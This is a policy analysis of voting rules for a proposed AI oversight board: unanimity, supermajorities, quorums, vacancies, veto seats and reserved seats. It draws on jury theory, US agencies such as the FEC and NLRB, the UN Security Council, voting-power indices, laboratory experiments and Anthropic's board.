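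Suppose Ana sits on a board of seven that must approve systems unanimously, and her evidence suggests a system is unsafe. Her vote changes the result only if the other six all vote yes. If they are voting on their own evidence, six people have separately judged the system safe. Her evidence cancels one of those judgments, and the remaining five multiply the odds of safety by 69. If half of all systems are unsafe, she should vote yes unless she considers a wrongful approval more than 69 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

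But if everyone reasons like this, six yes votes are weaker evidence. In the model's equilibrium, a member with doubts is indifferent between the two votes and votes yes some of the time. If the two mistakes are equally bad and equally likely, doubters on this board vote yes 70% of the time. Under unanimity, the board then approves 19.2% of unsafe systems and refuses 48.3% of safe ones, while a simple majority makes each mistake only 12.6% of the time. Adding members makes wrongful approvals under unanimity more common, from 14.1% on a board of three to 20.5% on a board of 11.

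The argument is weaker when members fear wrongful approvals more. If they consider one ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal, doubters vote yes only 22% of the time. The board then approves 0.4% of unsafe systems, about 18 times the rate under honest voting but still very low, and refuses 84.6% of safe ones. For a board that reviews dangerous systems, the main drawback of unanimity is therefore still wrongful refusal.

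*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) challenged the model for leaving out mistrials and discussion. If a split jury leads to a new trial, or if jurors can communicate to a limited extent, honest voting is an equilibrium under general conditions. Unanimous verdicts then have a lower chance of error than any alternative. A charter can imitate a mistrial by sending a split vote back for more tests. Ana's no vote would then delay the developer without ending the matter, so she would have less reason to suppress her doubts. Feddersen remained sceptical about discussion and told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

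### What happened in experiments

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory in a laboratory. Contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction, juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. A model in which people respond to incentives but make random errors can explain both the individual votes and the verdicts. Such errors matter under unanimity because one mistaken vote for acquittal prevents a conviction.

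In a later experiment, *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found that jurors who voted in turn behaved very differently from jurors who voted at the same time, although theory predicts that both will reach the same results. A charter should therefore specify the order of voting. The Sanhedrin, the Talmudic court for capital cases that Dewan studies, had its most junior judges vote first so that they couldn't defer to their seniors.

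Discussion had the largest effect. Goeree and Yariv's *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups whose members had either common or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the three rules produced significantly different results, in the directions theory predicted. Discussion reduced these differences considerably and improved decisions under every rule.

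This finding means the threshold matters less to an honest board's accuracy. If members discuss a case thoroughly before voting, a designer can choose the threshold mainly to resist capture and obstruction. The finding is less reassuring for a captured board. Participants in the experiment could have conflicting preferences, but a member working for the developer has a lasting reason to mislead colleagues, and discussion gives that member more opportunities to do so.

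### When unanimity suggests capture

A unanimous yes vote is normally the strongest evidence that a system is safe, but Dewan shows that this can change if an outsider may control the whole board. A captured board votes yes whether or not the system is safe. Seven honest members who are each right 70% of the time rarely all agree, so even a small chance of capture makes a 7–0 vote suspicious.

On this board, a 7–0 vote is weaker evidence of safety than a 6–1 vote if the chance of complete capture exceeds about 0.1%. If the chance is 1%, a 7–0 vote multiplies the odds of safety by 9.0, less than the 12.7 for a 5–2 vote. If it is 5%, a 7–0 vote multiplies the odds by 2.6, only slightly more than a 4–3 vote does.

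The Sanhedrin acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict. Dewan argues that this rule deterred capture because a fake dissent would have been expensive to arrange. The rule would probably work badly on an AI board, where a developer that controlled all seven members could tell one of them to vote no. Dewan also says the rule doesn't suit capture through a standing majority. His model leaves out that honest members often agree when the evidence is clear. A unanimous approval is better used as a reason for an outside check of the evidence, especially if staff or testers had raised serious doubts.

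### Four votes of six at the Federal Election Commission

When a board's members belong to two opposing groups, the approval threshold can prevent either group from acting alone. The US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats. No party may hold more than three, and most important actions need four votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission* (2009), Congress chose this structure to prevent partisan enforcement.

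If each party votes as a bloc, either one can prevent any action. Garrett (2025) notes in *Federal Election Commission* that four votes can be hard to find even with all six members present. When the vote is 3–3, the commission takes no action, which favours whoever is under investigation.

Deadlocks were nevertheless rare in the four years ending in 2007, when the commission held 2,600 votes on enforcement and deadlocked on 1% of them, according to The Washington Times (2012). In the next four years it voted on only 760 cases but deadlocked on more than 13%, so the number of deadlocks rose from about 26 to about 100. The threshold allowed three members to stop a case in both periods, so it can't explain the increase by itself. Members used that power more often after 2007.

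In *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Holman and Winchester found the same partisan split in audits, regulations and legal advice. Adav Noti, a former general counsel of the commission, told Michigan Public (2025) that it "was not accomplishing very much of any value" even when it had all its members.

The deadlock later ended when a bloc of three Republicans and one Democrat voted together to relax limits on raising and spending political money, according to AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024). One Democrat's vote was enough to get past a rule that had seemed to protect both parties by requiring them to agree. An AI board split evenly between industry supporters and safety advocates would have the same weakness.

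A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as seats become vacant. The commission had two members left in October 2026 (CBS News, *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law*, 2026). A Senate committee advanced two nominees on 1 December (Greenwood, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, 2026). If the Senate confirms both and nobody leaves, the commission will have four members and still need four votes, so any one member will be able to block a decision.

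### How the accounting board's threshold kept moving

The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules that American companies follow. The trustees of its parent body, the Financial Accounting Foundation, have repeatedly changed the board's voting rule, as the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards* recounts.

| Year | Votes needed | Reason for the change |
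|---|---|---|
| At first | Five of seven | Continued the two-thirds rule of earlier bodies |
| 1977 | Four of seven | Five votes seemed too high a hurdle |
| 1991 | Five of seven | To slow down controversial standards |
| 2002 | Four of seven | To make the board more efficient |

The 1991 change came partly in response to pressure from companies that had to apply the standards. If a new standard fails, the old one stays in force, so a company that dislikes a proposal benefits from a higher threshold. The change let opponents block a proposal with three votes against it instead of four, so they gained an advantage without persuading any board member.

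In April 2002 the trustees voted unanimously to return to a simple majority (Financial Accounting Foundation, 2002). They kept the board at seven members after considering public comments (Journal of Accountancy, 2002). In 2008 they decided to cut it to five and again considered requiring a supermajority. CFO magazine reported their concern that requiring four of five votes could let one member stall a rule. Blocking would take two refusals, so one member could stall a rule only if a colleague already opposed it.

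A committee of the American Accounting Association, which represents accounting academics, wanted to require a supermajority and opposed cutting the number of seats. It argued that a majority unable to persuade its own colleagues can't expect society to accept its standards. This argument is reasonable for rules that need willing compliance from thousands of companies, but weaker for an emergency halt, which doesn't depend on general acceptance.

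The dates show that a threshold offers little protection if someone else can change it. They don't show that a five-vote rule changed which standards passed, since members may have rewritten drafts to win a fifth vote. To protect the threshold, a charter should bar the developer from changing the voting rule and require at least as many votes to amend a threshold as to approve a model under it. If approving a model takes five votes but changing that rule takes only four, four members can lower the threshold and then approve any model.

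### Splitting the threshold by decision

A wrongful two-week pause usually does much less harm than the release of a dangerous system, so the decisions to pause and to release don't need the same threshold. The Sanhedrin used a split rule, requiring a bare majority to acquit but a majority of two to convict. A judge could also change his vote to acquittal but not to conviction.

On a board of seven, three votes could pause a running system for 14 days, four could extend the pause by 90 days, and five could approve a new release. If members are right 70% of the time, the three-vote rule would pause 97.1% of unsafe systems. It would also pause 35.3% of safe ones, which is tolerable only because the pause is short.

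The value of the pause depends on what the board learns during it. Suppose the developer must hand over test results that raise each member's accuracy to 80%, and members then judge the case afresh. The two votes together would impose a long stop on 93.9% of unsafe systems and 1.2% of safe ones. A single four-vote decision to halt, without the extra evidence, would stop 87.4% of unsafe systems and 12.6% of safe ones. If members learn nothing and repeat their votes, the two-step procedure gives the same results as the single vote. Real boards will probably fall between these cases, because members rarely forget their earlier opinions.

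Each step gives an outsider a different opportunity.

| Motion | Votes needed | Possible abuse | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a system for 14 days | Three | A competitor's three allies pause it again and again | Each member may support only one pause per system unless new evidence appears |
| Extend the pause by 90 days | Four | The developer withholds evidence until the pause ends | The 14 days don't run while the developer owes the board evidence |
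| Approve a release | Five | The developer resubmits nearly identical models until the board makes a mistake | The board votes again only after a material change or new evidence |

With the limit on repeated pauses, seven members can impose at most two three-vote pauses, or 28 days in total. But stopping the clock could let three members prolong a pause by demanding ever more evidence. The charter could require them to make all their requests in the first few days and let an outside expert settle disputes about whether the developer has complied.

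Resubmission can undermine even a strict approval threshold. With a threshold of five votes, the board approves 2.9% of unsafe systems on a single attempt. If the developer submits essentially the same unsafe model ten times and members judge it afresh each time, the chance of at least one approval is 25%. With a threshold of four, it is 74%. Limiting resubmissions may therefore improve safety more than raising the threshold by one vote.

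### What an expiry date changes

A temporary pause needs a rule for what happens when it ends. If the system restarts automatically, three members can't stop it for long, because they need a fourth vote to extend the pause. If restarting instead requires a new approval by five votes, the same three members can pause the system and then block the approval. This gives them a permanent veto, even though the charter appears to require four votes for a long stop. A pause without an expiry date has the same effect.

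Automatic restart is risky when nobody has been able to examine the danger. The charter could keep the system off until the board votes on the extension, and set a deadline for that vote. But if the board can't meet, the system must either restart or stay off by default, and the designer has to decide which failure is worse.

Approvals can also expire, for example after a year, so that an outsider who briefly controls five votes must find enough votes again to keep permission. Frequent renewal at the original threshold would cause many safe systems to lose approval, though. If seven members judge a safe system afresh each year with 70% accuracy, it has a 27% chance of passing three annual renewals that each require five votes. With a renewal threshold of three votes, 92% of safe systems and 4% of unsafe ones would pass all three. But a developer with three reliable allies on the board could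 then keep an unsafe system running.

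## Quorums, absences and vacant seats

Boards often vote with fewer members than they have seats because members fall ill, stand aside over a conflict of interest, resign, or stay away on purpose. A rule that looks safe with nine voters may let three members pass a motion when others are absent, or let three members block all business by staying away. Figures without a named source are new calculations.

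### Majority of what?

In a charter, "a majority" may mean a majority of all seats, of the members in office, or of the members present. The table shows how many yes votes each version requires on a nine-seat board.

| Members in office | Majority of all seats | Majority of members in office | Majority of those present, with a quorum of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | Five | Five | Three to five, depending on attendance |
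| Seven | Five | Four | Three or four |
| Five | Five, which is now unanimity | Three | Three |
| Four | Impossible | Three | No valid vote |

A quorum defined as a majority of the members in office also shrinks as seats fall vacant. If only three members of a nine-seat board remain, two of them can hold a valid meeting and together commit the board.

Suppose an outsider controls three of nine members and the other six always oppose it. With a quorum of five and a majority of those present, the outsider wins only if exactly two of the six attend. If fewer attend, there is no quorum, and if more attend, the three allies are not a majority. If each of the six attends 80% of the time, independently of the others, the outsider wins at 1.5% of meetings and has a 17% chance of winning at least one of 12. If each has only an even chance of reaching an emergency meeting, the outsider has a 23% chance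 of winning there. A charter with a low quorum therefore needs a minimum notice period and a way to vote remotely.

### Staying away as a veto

A high quorum prevents a small group from acting for the board but makes obstruction easier. If a board has n seats, v vacancies and a quorum of Q, the number of absentees who can stop all business is

n − v − Q + 1.

On a nine-member board with a fixed quorum of seven, three members can prevent a meeting by staying away. Each vacancy lowers that number by one, so after two resignations any single member can stop the board from meeting.

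Opponents can sometimes block a motion by staying away when they would lose by voting no. Suppose the quorum is at least seven, and six of the nine members support a halt while three oppose it. If the three attend, they lose 6–3. If they stay away, there is no valid vote and the system keeps running. This can also happen with a low quorum. If the quorum is five and only the motion's four supporters are present, an opponent who arrives to vote no completes the quorum and the motion passes 4–1. If the charter instead requires five yes votes and sets no quorum, an absence counts the same as a no vote, so nobody gains by staying away.

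The next table shows the tradeoff for a seven-member board that decides by a majority of those present and whose members each attend 80% of the time.

| Quorum | Fewest yes votes that can carry a motion | Absentees who can stop a full board | Chance of a quorum, all seats filled | Chance of a quorum, one seat vacant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Three | Four | 97% | 90% |
| Five | Three | Three | 85% | 66% |
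| Six | Four | Two | 58% | 26% |
| Seven | Four | One | 21% | None |

Raising the quorum from four to five makes the board easier to obstruct, yet three votes can still carry a motion. With a quorum of six, a motion needs at least four votes, but a board with one vacancy would fail to reach a quorum three times out of four.

### Power measures with abstention and absence

The standard Banzhaf measure assumes each member votes yes or no, so it can't distinguish an abstention from a no vote. *Ternary Voting Games* (Felsenthal and Machover, 1997) adds abstention as a third choice. On a board of n members, the other n − 1 can then vote in 3^(n − 1) ways, and a member's power is the share of these in which the motion passes if she votes yes and fails if she votes no.

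How a board counts abstentions strongly affects how often motions pass and how much power each member has. Suppose each of seven members is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain. If a motion needs four yes votes, it passes 17% of the time and each member has a power of 0.22. If it needs only more yes votes than no votes, it passes 41% of the time and each member has a power of 0.37. Felsenthal and Machover criticised earlier studies for ignoring the distinction between abstaining and voting no. In the UN Security Council, for example, a permanent member's no vote defeats a substantive resolution, but its abstention does not.

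Matthew Braham and Frank Steffen's *Voting Power in Games with Abstentions* (2002) instead treats abstention as an earlier decision, with members choosing whether to take part before they choose how to vote. This suits a board with a quorum, because attendance determines whether the board can vote at all. If everyone who attends the board of seven with 80% attendance votes by coin flip, a member who attends is pivotal 33% of the time with a quorum of four, but only 20% of the time with a quorum of six, because the board more often lacks a quorum.

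Both calculations treat absences as random, so they understate the power of members who stay away deliberately. An analyst should also find the smallest number of absences that would break the quorum.

### The empty seat on Anthropic's board

Anthropic's board had a vacancy for much of 2026. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's four seats, resigned in May, and loops noted in early October that the trust had not replaced him. On 28 October 凤凰网 still listed six directors and one empty seat. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members", meaning its seats, but the trust had elected only three of the six directors in office.

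Six directors can tie. Under the certificate of incorporation in force in October, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties as long as he was a director himself and had no conflict of interest in the matter, according to loops. His Banzhaf measure follows in three steps:

1. If he votes yes, a motion needs two more yes votes, because he can turn a 3–3 tie into approval.
2. If he votes no, it needs four yes votes from the other five directors, because he can turn a tie into defeat.
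3. He is therefore pivotal when two or three of the other five vote yes, which happens in 20 of the 32 ways they can vote.

That gives him 0.625. Each other director is pivotal in eight cases out of 32, or 0.25.

| Directors and tie rule | Chief executive | Each other director | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven directors | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.50 |
| Six directors, a tied motion fails | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.34 |
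| Six directors, chief executive breaks ties | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The tie-break lets the board reach a decision, but it has the same effect as giving the chief executive the empty seat's vote. If the three directors elected by the trust all oppose the other three, the chief executive's side wins. On a full board, the trust's fourth director could have given the trust's directors a 4–3 majority.

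Directors don't have to vote according to who elected them, so this split may never occur. Other alliances matter too. If the chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, always voted together and the other four directors flipped coins, the pair would get their way 94% of the time, compared with 81% on a full board.

These figures are for October. Anthropic adopted a new charter with its public offering in November, so the figures still apply only if that charter kept the tie-break and the seat is still empty. If the charter dropped the tie-break, a 3–3 vote leaves the default outcome in place. If the trust has filled the seat, a tie can occur only when someone abstains or an odd number of directors is absent.

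The quorum could matter even more than the vacancy. Anthropic is a Delaware company. Unless a company's own rules differ, Delaware law sets the quorum at a majority of the total number of directors and lets a majority of those present decide. Under those defaults, four directors could hold a valid meeting and three of them could pass a motion. If the chief executive could also break a 2–2 tie at such a meeting, he would need only one ally, although the two opponents could stop him by leaving before the vote.

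Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Stubbs filled one of two open positions in October. Between August and October, the trust had three trustees for five positions. Zinner describes a majority vote for choosing new trustees. If that means a majority of those in office, two people could have chosen the next trustee. If it means a majority of all five positions, all three had to agree.

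The four trustees in office can split 2–2 over a new director. If the chief executive still breaks board ties, that deadlock would extend his advantage on the board.

According to loops, an earlier version of Anthropic's certificate required certain matters to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred shareholders. The percentage counted only the directors then in office, so one vacancy on a board of seven would lower the requirement from five votes to four.

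### Agencies without a quorum

Some US federal agencies have gone months or years without a quorum. The National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and workers, has five seats and a quorum of three. In late 2007 its four members expected to lose their quorum, so they delegated the board's powers to a group of three. Under the law, two members were a quorum of such a group. One of the three left within days, and the remaining two decided almost 600 cases over the next 27 months.

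In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the National Labor Relations Board's two remaining members had lacked the authority to decide cases. The majority held that a group exercising the board's powers must keep three members. Two of them may act while the third is ill or disqualified, but not once the third seat is empty. The ruling called into question decisions that employers and unions had already relied on. An AI oversight board could face the same problem if a court found, long after a release, that the board's approval of it was invalid. The board's charter should therefore specify whether a committee keeps its powers when the full board loses its quorum.

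In January 2025 the labour board had two vacancies and exactly three members, so President Trump's removal of Gwynne Wilcox left it without a quorum. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against workplace discrimination, also has five seats and a quorum of three, but it had only one vacancy, so it lost its quorum when Trump removed two commissioners. Courts spent much of the year on whether he could lawfully remove such officials. Meanwhile the agencies couldn't take decisions that needed a quorum.

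| Agency | Seats | Quorum | Period without a quorum | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit Systems Protection Board | Three | Two | January 2017 to March 2022 | Five years and two months |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | Three | Two | April to October 2025 | Six months |
| National Labor Relations Board | Five | Three | January to December 2025, apart from Wilcox's brief court-ordered returns | Eleven months |
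| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Five | Three | January to October 2025 | Nine months |
| Federal Election Commission | Six | Four | Since the start of May 2025 | Nineteen months by December 2026 |

The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs. About 3,800 cases were waiting when it regained its quorum in 2022. Dismissed employees who had already lost before an administrative judge stayed dismissed by default while their cases waited.

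Disabling a board may also hurt the side that does it. The acting chair of the employment commission, Andrea Lucas, wanted to withdraw parts of its guidance on harassment but couldn't do so without a quorum. The commission rescinded the guidance in January 2026, after a new member restored the quorum. A developer that leaves an oversight board without a quorum faces the same problem if it needs the board's approval to release models, but not if it can release them unless the board objects.

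Vacancies at these agencies are unusually slow to fill because the president nominates members and the Senate confirms them. A body that picks its own members or directors can act faster. But the seat Kreps left was still empty more than five months later, even though the trust could fill it without a legislature's approval.

### Quorums that require a particular kind of member

Some boards can't meet unless a certain kind of member attends. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on human subjects. Federal rules require the board to have at least five members. Except in expedited reviews, more than half must attend, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific, such as a lawyer or a member of the clergy. Approval then requires a majority of those present.

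The rule guarantees that someone from outside science hears the case, but it also lets a lone nonscientist block a study by staying away. Suppose a board of five has one nonscientist, Chloe, who opposes a study that her four colleagues support. If she attends and votes no, the study passes 4–1, but if she stays away, the board can't approve it. By staying away, she also loses her chance to persuade her colleagues.

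The rule also makes the board less likely to have a quorum. If each of the five members attends 80% of the time, three or more turn up at 94% of meetings. Requiring Chloe to be one of them lowers this to 78%. If she has an alternate who can attend 80% of the meetings she misses, the figure rises to 93%.

An AI oversight board could adapt the rule by requiring that a member with no financial or professional ties to the developer be present. It should have at least two such members. With only one, an outsider could stop the board by keeping that person away, and that person's resignation would also stop it. The charter must also say whether a member who stands aside because of a conflict of interest still counts toward the quorum. Review boards generally don't count such members, so a conflict discovered during a meeting can end the meeting.

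### Keeping a depleted board working

A deadline for filling seats is useful only if missing it has a consequence. A charter could give the appointing body 60 days and then pass the choice to another body, such as a panel of retired judges. The second body must be at least as hard to influence as the first. Otherwise, an outsider who wants to influence the choice will try to delay the appointment until the deadline passes.

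Alternates are better suited to short absences. On the board of seven with 80% attendance and a quorum of six, giving each member an alternate who is available 80% of the time raises the chance of a quorum from 58% to 97%. But an outsider could win over an alternate and then arrange for the regular member to be busy. Whoever appoints a member should therefore name the alternate in advance, under the same conflict-of-interest rules, and the developer should have no say in when the alternate steps in.

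Holdover rules let members stay after their terms end until successors arrive. Federal election commissioners may stay indefinitely and members of the Merit Systems Protection Board may stay for up to a year, but members of the labour board must leave when their terms expire. These rules would have done little to prevent the losses of 2025, which came mostly from removals and resignations. They also give anyone who is happy with a sitting member a reason to block the successor.

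The number needed for a quorum can also fall temporarily as members leave. By law, two members of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission may act as a quorum for six months after its membership drops to two. This keeps urgent work going without letting two people run a five-seat agency permanently. An AI board could limit a reduced quorum further by letting it order pauses but not grant approvals.

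Counting the threshold on all seats protects best against a small group that acts while others are missing, because no absence or vacancy reduces the number of votes an outsider needs. But every empty seat then works as a no vote. Suppose the seven-member board with split thresholds always needs three votes to pause, four to extend a pause and five to approve, however many seats are filled. If three seats are vacant, the four remaining members can't approve anything, which is cautious as long as models stay off the market by default. Three of them can still order a pause, but extending it takes all four, so one member loyal to the developer can let the system restart.

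The rule for extensions could therefore count members in office instead, so with four in office an extension would need three votes. This protects the pause, but an outsider who wants to obstruct the developer needs fewer allies as seats empty. A minimum of three votes limits that risk. Approvals should still need five votes no matter how many seats are vacant, so that nobody can make a release easier to approve by driving members off the board.

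## Reserved seats, vetoes and votes by group

Thresholds and quorums apply equally to all members, but a charter can also give particular people or groups a special role. Four devices do this, and they confer very different powers. The table applies each one to a five-member board that needs three votes. Figures without a named source are new calculations that assume every member votes yes or no.

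| Device | Example | What the favoured or limited group can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved seat | One seat is for an independent safety researcher | Cast one vote of five |
| Cap on a group's seats | At most two members may have worked for an AI developer | Neither carry nor block a motion |
| Veto seat | No motion passes without the safety researcher's vote | Block any motion |
| Support from each group | A motion needs a yes from both the two technical members and the three public members | Block any motion if the whole group refuses |

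### How many reserved seats a group needs

A group that votes together can block a motion if it holds at least n − q + 1 seats, where n is the size of the board and q is the number of votes needed to pass. If a board of seven needs five votes to approve a release, independent researchers need three reserved seats to have a joint veto.

Some blockchain projects apply this arithmetic to their security councils, which can change the network's software in an emergency. They require enough members from outside the developer to block a change. On an eight-member council that needs six votes to act, three outsiders are enough. The developer's five members then can't make a change alone, but neither can the three outsiders, so the rule is a poor way to guarantee an emergency halt.

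Workers in many German companies elect part of the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives, but they have too few seats to block its decisions. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) explains that workers fill a third of the seats in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees. They fill half in larger companies, but the shareholders' side has a tie-breaking vote.

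On a board of nine with three worker directors, the workers' power depends almost entirely on how the other six vote. If the six each vote independently and at random, and the workers vote as a bloc, the workers win 89% of the time. If the six also vote as a bloc, the workers lose every disagreement. Even with half the seats, the workers lose if the shareholders' side is united, but they need only one defector to win.

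*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) studied the effects of requiring companies to give workers a third of board seats. A 1994 German reform ended this requirement for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. The researchers compared corporations founded just before and just after the cutoff date, and used limited liability companies, whose rules didn't change, as a control group. Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 4%.

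One explanation Jäger and Schoefer offer is that shareholders can always outvote a minority of worker directors. Wages are a hard test of the directors' influence, however, because these boards don't set them directly and many German companies follow industry-wide agreements. Worker directors may have affected how much companies invested. Companies that had them held 40% to 50% more fixed capital, although the estimate is imprecise. Jäger and colleagues think regular contact between workers and owners may be the reason. For an AI oversight board, the study suggests that a minority of reserved seats can bring in information and a different point of view, but can't be relied on to stop a determined majority.

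### Caps, and whether labels predict votes

A cap works in the opposite direction. To keep a group from blocking motions, a charter must limit it to at most n − q seats. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has both a cap and reserved seats for accountants. The U.S. Code's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade* gives the board five members and requires that "two members, and only 2 members" be or have been certified public accountants.

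If motions need three votes, the two accountants can neither pass nor block one by themselves. If motions needed four, the two could block any of them, so a designer who raises a threshold must recheck every cap. The law also counts former accountants toward the cap, which stops the profession from gaining a third seat by having someone resign from practice. A cap on AI developers' seats should also cover past employees, at least for some years.

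A cap limits the expertise on a board. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that having only two accountants leaves the board with a critical gap in its knowledge of auditing. An AI board could address the same objection by hiring technical staff who advise the members but don't vote.

How well a cap works also depends on whether the label it uses predicts how people vote. More than half of US federal multimember agencies cap the number of members from one political party, usually at a bare majority. Sceptics long argued that presidents could evade these caps by appointing members of the other party who secretly agreed with them.

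Feinstein and Hemel (2018) tested this in *Partisan Balance With Bite* by estimating the views of 578 people appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. They used campaign donations to place each person on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative), then measured the average gap between appointees from the president's party and those from the other party.

| President | Gap between the two groups of appointees |
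|---|---|
| Carter | 0.80 |
| Reagan | 0.80 |
| George H. W. Bush | 1.01 |
| Clinton | 1.62 |
| George W. Bush | 1.70 |
| Obama | 1.92 |

The law's effect more than doubled even though the law changed little. Feinstein and Hemel favor the explanation that the parties sorted themselves by ideology, which left few liberal Republicans or conservative Democrats to appoint. They found no sign that the gap depended on whether the president's opponents controlled the Senate. They caution that they measured the diversity of the agencies, not the quality of the agencies' decisions.

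The labels "independent" and "industry" are weaker guides to a member's views than party membership is today. An academic who has never worked for an AI developer may still depend on one for computing power or research access, and a former employee may have left in protest. A cap on one group's seats on an AI board will therefore probably resemble the party caps of the Carter years more than those of the Obama years, unless the charter defines the group by specific ties such as pay, shares and research funding.

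A party cap of three also keeps a five-member commission close to changing hands. A new president who inherits three opponents and two allies can gain a majority by replacing one opponent, but would have to replace three if all five members were opponents. The cap therefore makes it quicker for an honest appointer to rescue a captured board and for a dishonest one to capture a board.

### What a veto seat does

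Suppose Ana has a veto on the board of five, so a motion needs her vote and at least two others. She is pivotal if she joins a coalition third, fourth or fifth, because at least two colleagues have already joined and the motion still needs her vote. This happens in three fifths of the orders, so her Shapley–Shubik index is 0.6. Each colleague is pivotal only when joining third, after Ana, which gives an index of 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.1. Without the veto, each of the five members has an index of 0.2.

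| Rule | Ana's Shapley–Shubik index | Each colleague's | Ana's Banzhaf measure | Each colleague's | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes, no veto | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Three votes including Ana's | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.688 | 0.188 | 0.34 |
| Same, but the other four can override her together | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.38 |

If three colleagues could override the veto, it would have no effect, because any three members could then pass a motion. On a board this small, the veto has an effect only if an override must be unanimous.

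With the veto, an outsider still needs three people to carry a motion, but one of them must be Ana. The number needed to block a motion falls from three to one. A veto seat for an independent safety expert therefore makes sense for approving releases when models stay off the market by default. If the expert could also veto halts, a developer would need to win over only one person to keep a dangerous system running. The charter should specify what happens when the seat is empty, or a single resignation could stop all business.

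The best-known vetoes belong to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In 1954, when the Council had 11 members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, Shapley and Shubik calculated that the permanent members had 98.7% of the power. Each had more than 90 times the power of an elected member. The Council now has 15 members and needs nine votes, but the permanent members' share has fallen only to 98.1%. The elected members' combined share rose, but it is now split among ten members instead of six, so each one's share fell from 0.22% to 0.19%.

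On the Banzhaf measure, each permanent member of today's Council is about ten times as powerful as an elected one, compared with about 105 times on the Shapley–Shubik index. The Shapley–Shubik ratio is higher because that index gives much more weight to very large coalitions, in which only a veto holder can still be pivotal. Both ratios understate one protection for the elected members, who can block any resolution if seven of the ten withhold their votes. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), smaller countries insisted on a high threshold so that the permanent members would need several of their votes, and this threshold combined with the vetoes makes gridlock the default.

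A charter can also give every member a veto without requiring everyone to vote yes. Members choose yes, no or veto, and a motion passes if it has a majority and no vetoes. A member with mild doubts can vote no without blocking the motion, so she has less reason to hide them than under unanimity. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, found that majority rule with such a veto combined members' knowledge better than unanimity did, as theory predicts. The finding assumes that members want the right decision, and a single captured member can still block any motion.

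### Veto holders in the laboratory

In most experiments on vetoes, participants divide money. The results therefore apply more to bargaining, such as negotiating the conditions attached to a release, than to a simple vote on safety.

In *Veto power in committees* (2010), Kagel, Sung and Winter had three-member committees divide money that shrank by either 5% or 50% whenever a proposal failed. Committees with a veto holder took longer to decide and reached less consensus, and members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than veto holders. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that members without a veto accepted smaller shares when delay was expensive. A developer facing a veto holder is in a similar position if each week of delay costs it sales.

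The veto holder got a much smaller share than theory predicted. *The Paradox of New Members* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2007) reports figures from an earlier version of the study by Kagel and colleagues, for inexperienced participants when delay cost them little money. When the veto holder and one partner shared all the money, the veto holder got 62% if she had made the proposal, compared with a predicted 92%, and 52% if the partner had, compared with a predicted 80%.

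Drouvelis and colleagues ran an experiment with 160 students in Nottingham. Groups of three divided 120 points. One member had three votes and the other two had two each. When a proposal needed five votes, the member with three had a veto and earned 69.5 points on average. When a proposal needed four, any two members could pass it, and the member with three votes earned 41.4 on average. Another version kept the threshold at five but added a fourth member with one vote. The three members with fewer votes could then pass a proposal together, so the member with three votes no longer had a veto.

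The next table compares average earnings in the last four of the ten periods, once participants had some experience, with two sets of predictions. The bargaining predictions come from Drouvelis and colleagues. The others are newly calculated by multiplying each member's Shapley–Shubik index by 120.

| Rule | Member | Bargaining theory | Shapley–Shubik index | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
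| Veto | Three votes | 118 | 80 | 78.7 |
| Veto | Two votes | 1 | 20 | 20.6 |
| No veto | Three votes | 40 | 40 | 40.8 |
| No veto | Two votes | 40 | 40 | 39.6 |
| Fourth member added | Three votes | 44.8 | 50 | 51.0 |
| Fourth member added | Two votes | 30.4 | 30 | 30.6 |
| Fourth member added | One vote | 14.5 | 10 | 7.7 |

The Shapley–Shubik index fits the experiment's seven averages very well. This supports Felsenthal and Machover's view that the index is about how a prize is divided, although one experiment with seven averages can't prove it. The veto game has the same winning coalitions as the contest over Anthropic's designated director, in which the trust needs either the nominating committee or the employees.

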